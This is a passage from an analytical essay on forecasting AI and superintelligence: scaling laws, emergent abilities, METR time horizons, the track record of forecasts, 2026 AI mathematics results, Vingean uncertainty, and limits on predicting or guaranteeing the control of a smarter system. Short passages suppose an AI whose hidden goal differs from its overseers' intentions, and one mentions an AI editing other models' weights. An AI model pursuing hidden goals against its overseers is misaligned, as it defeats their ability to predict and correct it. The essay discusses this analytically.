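Stanford's argument still applies to superintelligence in one important way, because a machine that did science far better than people would presumably develop theories we haven't conceived, and some of its abilities would depend on them. The effects of those abilities may be easier to imagine than the theories. Karni and Vierø note that when Enrico Fermi produced the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942, electricity and explosions were already familiar. A forecaster in 1890 could not have described nuclear fission but could have worried about a much bigger bomb. Similarly, people may be able to list many things a superintelligence might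 achieve without knowing how it would achieve them.

### How much is "largely"?

Capabilities have no natural unit, so "largely unforeseen" cannot be read as a literal proportion. Stanford describes the possible theories in science as "difficult if not impossible to individuate sharply", and capabilities are no easier to count.

Suppose an AI turns out to have ten new capabilities and forecasters predicted nine of them, or 90%, missing only its ability to find flaws in software. If someone else counts finding each of ninety kinds of flaw as a separate capability, the forecasters predicted nine of 99 capabilities, or about 9%, for the same AI.

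The ADM+S Centre's *What is AI superintelligence?* describes a proposal that a superintelligence must be open-ended from a human point of view, meaning it keeps producing things people find new. Its output would then be unforeseen by definition. But new output doesn't require a new capability, since a novelist can surprise readers with every book while doing the same kind of work.

It is more useful to weigh capabilities by their consequences. "Largely unforeseen" could mean that more than half of what a superintelligence changed in the world would come from abilities missing from a list that forecasters had written beforehand. Each entry on the list would have to be specific enough for somebody to act on. "Finding flaws in software" is specific enough, because a software company could prepare for it, but "doing very clever things" is not. People would still disagree about which abilities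 caused which changes, but they would be arguing about the same claim.

### "It could do anything" and "there is nothing to plan for"

A superintelligence would have limits even if we can't predict its capabilities, and some things we can't rule out may be impossible. A beginner may have no idea what a grandmaster will do next, but the grandmaster still can't checkmate with only a king. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics and mathematics limit any system. They don't assume that one could cure ageing or build nanobots that rearrange matter at will.

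Uncertainty about each capability on a list is no reason to expect all of them, even if no law of nature forbids any of them. If ten capabilities were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of getting all ten would be 1 in 1,024. In reality they would probably be linked, which would make the chance higher, but that link would need to be argued for. A system with a jagged profile could also have weaknesses that nobody had imagined.

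Planning can help even when people don't know what to expect, though some conclude that it is pointless. Steele and Stefánsson compare unknown possibilities to potholes that a driver can't see. The driver can still slow down and leave more room. Similarly, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records has some protection against a cyberattack, whatever method the attacker uses.

For choices that depend on how the future turns out, Steele and Stefánsson point to *scenario planning*, in which planners pick the few most important factors and combine their extreme values. Climate researchers have done this with population and technology. For superintelligence, the obvious factors are how soon it arrives and how strong it is, which gives four combinations that planners can prepare for without guessing what the machine will invent. Genewein and colleagues recommend keeping several forecasts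 at once and revising them often as new measurements come in.

Such precautions have limits because each depends on an assumption about what the surprise will be. Driving slowly helps with potholes but not with a falling tree, and keeping records offline won't protect a hospital whose staff are persuaded to hand them over. A planner who can't describe the danger can still ask which precautions would work against the widest range of dangers and what they would cost.

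## Forecasting capabilities from existing systems, and how well it has worked

Most numerical forecasts of AI fit a curve to measurements of existing systems and extend it. To predict what a future system could do, forecasters have to estimate how much computing power its developers will use, how well the resulting model will predict text, how it will score on tests, and what useful work those scores translate into. The estimates get less reliable at each step.

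### From computing power to useful work

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Its *training loss* measures how badly it does this, averaged over all the words. If the model gives the correct word a probability of p, its loss on that word is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%.

*Scaling laws* are formulas that relate a model's loss to its computing power, data and size. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore reduces the loss by about 11%. Some of their trends held over a ten-million-fold range. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

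Scaling laws work better than anything else in AI forecasting, but they have limits. Genewein and colleagues note that they have been highly predictive over a limited range and that simple ones sometimes break down. A newer problem is that much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. This can make a model far better at mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so the improvement doesn't show up in the loss.

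The loss is also a poor measure of any particular ability, because it is an average over all the words the model predicts. Suppose one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. The model has more or less learned arithmetic. Its loss on those words falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.000045, which is too small to see on a graph.

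OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 shows how uneven the results can be. The company successfully predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from the results of much smaller models. Another test, called "hindsight neglect", asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got bigger, so extrapolating from their results would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

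Such failures may be common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalyzed existing data and found that scores on particular tasks followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time.

Correctly forecasting a test score does not settle what the score means. The 2025 Second Thoughts essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

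### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many examples of emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models' scores did not predict. On a test of simple arithmetic, for instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply.

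Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer to a ten-step problem counts only if every step is right. If the steps succeed independently, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
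|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten steps are right | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Across the table, accuracy per step rises by less than a quarter, while the chance of a correct answer rises eightfold. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two marking schemes, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers gave partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared.

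This explains the graphs well, but it helps forecasters less than one might hope. People often need the whole answer to be right, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is useless. To predict when a model will get the whole answer right, a forecaster has to know its future accuracy per step very precisely. For a job with a hundred steps, an accuracy of 95% per step gives a success rate of 0.6%, and 99% gives 37%, so an error of four percentage points would make the forecast badly wrong.

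Some sudden jumps in capability may still be real. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same model, changing only the random numbers used in training. On some tasks, each copy tended either to learn the skill or to miss it almost entirely, and larger models were more likely to learn it. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would see a jump, even though the chance of learning the skill had risen gradually. Companies can seldom afford to train their largest model twice, so they can't easily rule out this kind of luck.

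AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 looks like emergence on a much larger scale. Early in the year, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, was a "pretty good baseline" for what to expect from the best models. By the end of July, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, AI had helped to refute the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture. A proof fails if one essential step is wrong, so it resembles the ten-step problem with many more steps. A steady improvement in accuracy could therefore have produced this sort of leap.

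### One scale for many tests

Most tests are useful for only a few years. At first every model fails, and before long every model gets nearly full marks, so no single test can track progress for a decade. *Benchmark stitching* joins short-lived tests into one long scale. Anson Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They give each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and assume that the two are related to the score like this:

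score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number *a* measures how steeply scores on a test rise as models improve. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose a is 1, an easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a hard test has a difficulty of 4. A model with a capability of 1 scores 73% on the easy test and 5% on the hard one. A better model, with a capability of 3, scores 95% and 27%. If a later model scores 88% on the hard test, its capability must be 6, and it doesn't need to take the easy test. This is possible because the second model's scores on both tests fix the difference between their difficulties.

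The scale has no natural zero, so a model with a capability of 6 isn't "twice as capable" as one with a capability of 3, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. But the scale can be used to compare how fast models improve. METR used an index of this type to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

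Such a comparison assumes that a point means as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom, which nobody can really check. It also depends on which tests go into the index. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have worked especially hard on these subjects, partly because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

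### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon* measures an AI's capability by how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the AI completes 50% of the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it by timing people with relevant expertise on software tasks, which took them from about a second to around eight hours, and then giving the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

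Researchers tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). GPT-2, the oldest, couldn't do anything that took a person more than a minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months.

The 50% success threshold is arbitrary, and other thresholds give very different horizons. For the model with a twelve-hour horizon in early 2026, the horizon at 80% success was about a tenth as long. METR's curve is symmetrical when time is on a logarithmic scale, so the same model should succeed about 20% of the time on tasks ten times as long, or around 120 hours. A company that could cheaply recognise and discard the failures might accept that success rate.

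In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

A forecaster using the original trend would have expected much less. Starting from 59 minutes in March 2025, twenty months at one doubling every seven months gives about seven hours. But Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, calculated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days during 2025. Twenty months at that pace gives 22 hours, which is fairly close. The forecast depended mostly on how much past data the forecaster chose to fit, and in March 2025 the right choice wasn't obvious.

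That choice matters even more over longer periods. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold in two years, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about a hundredfold. METR originally projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. At the newer pace, a 27-hour horizon would reach that length around September 2027.

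### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's test is running out of difficult tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as the models improved (METR, 2026). Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and newer models might find the tasks easy by the time the researchers finished.

METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and estimated its time horizon at about twelve hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR. Only 19 of the tasks took people longer than eight hours, and many of those times were educated guesses rather than measurements. The model solved 14 of the 19 at least once. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that the most famous chart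 in AI might soon be obsolete.

After harder tasks are added, the old and new results no longer fit on one trend line. Going from twelve hours in February to 27 hours in November would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, far slower than METR's figure of 3.6 months. The new tasks are presumably harder for their length than the old ones, so anyone comparing a time horizon from early 2026 with one from late 2026 has to check which tasks each came from.

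Cotra also doubts that the unit makes sense for very long tasks. Fixing one small bug is hard to split among several people, but almost any month-long project can be divided into parts. A 50-minute school test with a hundred questions, for example, is really a hundred thirty-second tasks. If all long projects were like this, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could do projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task would take a whole team instead.

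Some of the most important work is hard to score, however long the task is. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Forecasts of AI's ability to do research should probably give such results a lot of weight, because choosing a good research question is more like these tasks than like fixing bugs.

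### The gap between tests and workplaces

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, AI agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, the best public models had about the same success rate on work that would take a person up to 27 hours, roughly nine times as long. OpenAI's agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

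Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), takes this gap as evidence that forecasts from METR's chart are badly misleading. He argues that test tasks have to be tidy enough for a program to mark, and that real work isn't. He also finds that the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. One of these forecasts was *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research.

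He is right about the gap, but OpenAI's figures don't suggest that workplace progress is slow. In March, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. The real improvement may have been larger, because people tend to give an assistant harder jobs as it gets better.

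*AI 2027* can also look very different when scored on another measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that the speedup METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster can overestimate how long AI can work unaided while underestimating how much it speeds up the people who use it.

### Abilities that no trend line contains

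A trend line extends a quantity that someone has already chosen to measure. Second Thoughts gives the example of a forecaster in 2013 looking at speech recognition scores. She might have predicted the 2015 scores quite well, but she could not have learned from the data that reading comprehension would start to improve rapidly after 2016.

Stitching and time horizons don't solve this problem. A rising index implies that future models will do better on today's tests and probably on harder ones, but it doesn't show what the harder ones will cover. A 200-hour horizon would mean that AI could do many 200-hour software projects. Neither method would have led anyone to expect Astra's skill at editing other models' weights, because there was no test of that skill to extrapolate from.

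People can still guess at new abilities in other ways, such as asking what a system could do if it had several existing skills at once. These guesses rely on imagination, and the fitted curve adds only a rough idea of when the system might be good enough.

### The record

Anyone can check a forecast that has a clear question and a date. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made the best-known early forecast of this kind in 1965, when he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do".

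Later forecasters gave numbers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts from Hypermind, a platform where people compete to predict events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament with 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on earlier questions, and 80 experts in AI and other subjects. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, another nonprofit, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

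| Forecaster and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | When can machines do any work a person can? | By 1985 | Not by 1985, and not yet |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Best accuracy on images altered to fool a program, by June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Will AI reach gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% chance | Yes, in July 2025 |
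| Experts in the same tournament, 2022 | The same | 8.6% chance | Yes, in July 2025 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | When can AI solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem? | Even chance by about 2050 | November 2026, when a mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours in November, on different tasks |
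| Greenblatt, for 2026 | How much will AI speed up AI research? | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About twice as fast at Anthropic, mostly because of AI |

The tournament's most famous error was on the olympiad question, for which superforecasters had given a likely date of 2035 and experts 2030. When the institute scored the early results in 2025, it found that both groups had also underestimated progress on three other AI tests. On average across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

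The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as hydrogen made with renewable power, so the results don't show that forecasters underestimate technology in general. Across all the scored questions, experts were no more accurate than superforecasters. The institute also found no clear link between a person's accuracy on these short-term questions and their view of the long-term risk from AI, so the results don't help much in deciding whose forecasts of superintelligence to trust.

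Some recent forecasts of AI progress were too high. Early in 2025, Greenblatt thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours.

Cotra's forecasts suggest that someone who has just underestimated progress can easily overcorrect. In January 2026, her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called that much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was closer to her January forecast than to her revised one, though the comparison isn't quite fair because METR had moved to harder tasks and was testing only public models.

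### What surveys of experts measure

Surveys cover dates further in the future than most tournaments do, and small changes in the question can shift the answer by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answer gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked others about every *occupation* instead, the date for an even chance was 2116.

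The answer for "every occupation" is 69 years later than the answer for "every task". It should be no later, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. The most likely explanation is that "every occupation" made people think of nurses, judges and priests, while "every task" sounded like a list of technical problems.

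The dates also change quickly from one survey to the next. In 2022 they were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. A year later they were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, probably because ChatGPT had come out in between.

Earlier surveys asked about superintelligence itself. *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) reproduces results from four groups surveyed between 2011 and 2013, which Bostrom used in his 2014 book. Together, the groups gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. They put the chance of superintelligence within two years of that at 10%, and within thirty years at 75%. The hundred most-cited AI researchers gave lower figures of 5% and 50%. These forecasts can't be checked until people agree that human-level AI has arrived.

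A survey like this is decent evidence of what researchers would say if asked, but poor evidence of when anything will happen, because changing one noun in the question could easily have shifted any of its dates by decades.

### Thirty-two open problems in six months

Mathematics offers an unusually clear measure of progress, because people have listed its open problems for centuries and a proof settles a problem for good. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong author djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked which had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

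For comparison, AI Impacts' 2014 *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* recorded how long conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia had stayed open. Half were still open after about a hundred years. At that rate, people would solve about 0.35 of any hundred open problems in six months, so the recent pace is roughly ninety times the historical one. The historical rate is only approximate, because some conjectures become famous for having stayed open so long. But it implies about 21 solutions per hundred problems between 1992 and 2025, which is compatible with djbinder's count.

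Ranking by mentions favours old problems in crowded fields, and AI companies probably try the famous ones first, so a random sample of open problems might have a lower success rate. The count also leaves out failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 of them on 6 October. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the 4,000, and proved special cases of another 27% of the 372. Each result took roughly three hours of computing.

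Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues give almost the same share, 21%, for OpenAI's release. These figures don't support the suspicion some people had that AI was mostly finding counterexamples, which can be done by searching through enough cases.

Nobody seems to have forecast this particular count, but the 2023 survey included a similar question, and respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. Mathematicians closer to the work were also surprised. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, had expected a few of the open problems he discussed publicly to be solved eventually. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that they were all solved in one night. Tim Santens wrote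 in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought one of the results, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

One result surprised people in a different way, because OpenAI's model found a method for multiplying very large numbers slightly faster than most experts had believed possible. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), writes that very few people would have predicted that anyone could beat this limit. Forecasters who asked when AI would prove the accepted limit would have wrongly assumed that it was correct.

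People had the idea of computers proving new theorems for nearly seventy years, but were wrong about when the capability would arrive and how strong it would be. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. Some of the methods were familiar too. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems.

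### What the errors have in common

The recent forecasts that were much too low were nearly all about mathematics, programming or AI research, where a program can check at least some of the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Forecasts about everything a person can do have tended to run too high, as Simon's did, because one lasting weakness in an AI system is enough to make them wrong. A forecaster who used the olympiad result to predict how soon AI would replace nurses could overestimate progress as Simon did.

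Changes of method also surprised forecasters. Most forecasters in 2021 and 2022 extended the trends of the time and couldn't have known how much models would gain from practising on problems and reasoning at length. Another change of method could speed up progress again, or the gains from the current methods could run out. Anyone who fits a steeper line to the recent data is assuming that neither will happen soon.

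Correcting for all this by moving every date closer would be a mistake. Several of the misses in the table reflect the same event, AI becoming very good at mathematics, so they are not independent. The misses are also a biased sample, because surprises like the olympiad result get most of the attention.

The record also covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask. The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked about the olympiad, so we know that superforecasters were wrong about it. They didn't ask whether one AI would be able to repair another by editing its weights, so there is no forecast to score. The scores don't measure how many of a future system's abilities such a list of questions would miss.

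## Predicting a mind more capable than one's own

Forecasts from test scores and trend lines concern how capable a system will be. Predicting its actions is a different problem, and Vernor Vinge came to doubt that people could do this for a mind much more capable than their own. He never wrote a sequel to his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" about the first human with amplified intelligence, though he thought it important, but he did once try something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that, as Vinge remembered it, began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, reprints Vinge's recollection.

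Novelists can write detectives cleverer than themselves by spending a week on a deduction that the detective makes in a second, but this works only if the detective's mind is just a faster version of the novelist's. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and thought that most speculation about superhuman intelligence went no further. He suggested that extra time might not help us predict a stronger mind any more than it would help a dog reach a human insight. He concluded that superhuman intelligence would bring a point at which "our models must be discarded".

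Five years later, in *Singularity*, a reply to critics, Vinge (1998) made a milder claim, that progress would only become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He added that he liked to speculate about what came afterwards, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. The milder claim is much easier to accept, because if people could foresee nothing about a world with superintelligence, they would have no reason to prefer one way of building it to another.

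### Knowing who will win

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2008 that people can predict the outcome of a stronger player's game without being able to predict the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing chess against "Mr. G", a grandmaster who isn't in the running for the title. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. If asked to guess the next move, he would give the best one he could find, whichever player's turn it was. He would still bet on Kasparov, because his belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about how the game will end, which the result can prove wrong.

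The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, turns this kind of belief into a number:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's lead in rating points. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating lead | 0 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score per game | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

A chess player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 points in 100 games. A spectator can work this out from the two ratings without knowing how to play chess. Predicting every move the winner makes is much harder. If the spectator had a 50% chance of guessing each move, independent of the other guesses, they would get all forty of the winner's moves right in about one in a trillion forty-move games.

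*Vingean uncertainty* is the combination of uncertainty about a more capable agent's actions and confidence about the outcome it will reach. It differs from uncertainty about dice. Arbital illustrates the difference with two chess opponents, the computer Deep Blue and an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On every turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents.

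You would nevertheless lose to Deep Blue and probably beat RandomBlue. Suppose that on every turn you give a 5% probability to some terrible-looking move. RandomBlue will play such a move about twice in a forty-move game, and you can be pleased each time. If Deep Blue plays one, you should worry, because Deep Blue chose it over all the moves you thought were better. Your probabilities are the same for both opponents, but they leave out *why* the opponent makes the move. A forecaster with unlimited computing power would not have this problem, because it could work out where each move led.

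### Goals, surroundings and skill

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, even without knowing where in the city they started. To predict this, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

People can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. For example, someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict tomorrow's room temperature, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather. Such predictions are only as good as the knowledge behind them.

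Suppose a spectator thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has bribed the stronger player to lose, and that a bribed player would certainly lose. With a lead of 800 rating points, the stronger player's expected score is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.89. A lead of 2,000 points would raise it only to 0.90. Once a player is strong enough, more skill adds almost nothing to the spectator's confidence in a win, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the player is trying to win. If the friend in the car secretly wants Yudkowsky to miss his flight, better planning by the friend makes Yudkowsky more likely to miss it.

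Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Developers train a language model instead, and have to infer its goal, if it has one, from its behaviour. Even the intended goal may be too vague to predict much from. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example "make the world better".

People can make some predictions about a superintelligence without knowing its goal. An example on Arbital is the discovery of a giant alien machine. If it contained superconducting cables, we could guess that they moved energy efficiently and that something intelligent had built the machine, even without knowing what the energy was for. Many goals require energy, so a forecaster may be surer of a superintelligence's methods than of its aims. This adds to the chess example, but it gives a forecaster rather little to work with, because a machine that cures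 diseases and one that makes weapons would both need a lot of electricity.

In a 1990s reply to Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, Nick Bostrom thought that people could predict much more. A superintelligence's creators would choose its values, and its technology would let it shape the world to suit those values. To predict the distant future, we would mainly need to work out what the creators will value, and Bostrom expected there to be fairly few possibilities. The argument depends on the superintelligence having the values its creators intended, and Bostrom's later work is largely about how they might fail to give it those values.

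The surroundings matter because the world, unlike chess, has no fixed rules, or at least none that we fully know. A superintelligence might use a method that nobody had conceived of, which is the problem of unawareness again. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's observation that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain. Unknown methods can only help the machine reach its goal, so they are no reason to expect it to fail. But in chess we know that winning is possible. If a superintelligence tried to reverse ageing, we could be sure of its skill and its goal and still not know whether it would succeed, because reversing ageing may be impossible.

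Skill is also easier to measure in chess than in running a country or starting a scientific field. A chess rating summarises many games against opponents who have also played one another. There is no comparable record for the other two tasks, and a system's results in chess or programming are only indirect evidence of how well it would do them.

Extra skill can also make no difference, as between careful players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. We still couldn't predict a superintelligence's exact moves in that game, but only because several moves are often equally good, not because of its intelligence.

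### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn the intuition about moves into a theorem. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions that an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. His proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
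2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The argument works well for chess. Someone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, quickly enough to use the prediction, could play that move and would be as good as Deep Blue. Because its programmers had built a player better than themselves, they could not predict its moves.

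The proof that nobody can predict every decision shows only that each forecaster will get at least one wrong. A forecaster could still be right 999,999 times out of a million. Some decisions are also easy to predict. If exactly one move gives immediate checkmate, a beginner who spots it can be nearly certain that a grandmaster will play it, even though the beginner would play far worse than the grandmaster in most other positions.

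The proof doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts either. At the start of a chess game White has twenty legal moves, and anyone can give each of them a probability of 5%. Such forecasts are *well calibrated*, meaning that moves given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, but they are useless. A somewhat better player can shift some of the probability from silly moves to sensible ones, which makes the forecast useful. Yampolskiy accepts that his result doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance, and that people may be able to predict a system's overall outcome without predicting the steps.

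A person could predict a program's decisions without being as intelligent as the program, by working through its code by hand. In John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a person similarly answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. But a language model that uses 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word, so a person doing one a second would need more than 6,000 years to predict the next word.

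A second computer could do the same job as fast as the original. Developers who run a copy of a model in a test environment are predicting the original's decisions in this way, and they don't have to be as clever as the model. The copy is a reliable guide only if it receives the same inputs as the original, including any random numbers. Matching the inputs is feasible for one answer to one question, but much harder for a year of dealing with people, because nobody can give the copy their replies in advance.

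Even Yampolskiy doesn't seem to regard the proof as watertight. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of such results and grades their proofs. It marks this one as proven but not rigorous, with a query about the definition of "superhuman". The query is justified, because Bostrom's definition requires superiority in only *virtually* all domains. A person could therefore match a superintelligence in some domain, and predict it there, without contradicting the definition.

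Yampolskiy also suggests a rule of thumb that surprise should be proportional to the gap in intelligence between the forecaster and the system. RandomBlue is a counterexample because it is worse at chess than you are, yet it surprises you as often as your own forecasts imply.

He concludes from unpredictability that AI can be made safer but never completely safe. That doesn't follow from the proof. A person playing against a chess program can't predict its moves, but if the game software rejects illegal moves, they can be certain it will never move a bishop like a knight. Guaranteeing that a system is safe requires knowing that it can't take any forbidden kind of action, not which action it will take.

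### Rice's theorem

Some guarantees of this kind cannot be fully automated. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a particular message. Under the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The proof relies on Turing's result that no general method can identify which programs run forever. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever send the command "attack". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its outputs blocked and then sends "attack". The new program would send "attack" only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program finishes. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

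In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used an argument of this type to conclude that nobody can guarantee control over a superintelligence in general. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* disputes their use of the argument. The paper builds a separate mathematical framework for traits of machines, such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and finds that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether these traits are decidable. They may still be undecidable for some other reason.

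The theorem doesn't apply to some traits, such as whether a program answers a given question within a thousand steps. That depends on how the program computes as well as on what it computes, and anyone can find out by running it for a thousand steps.

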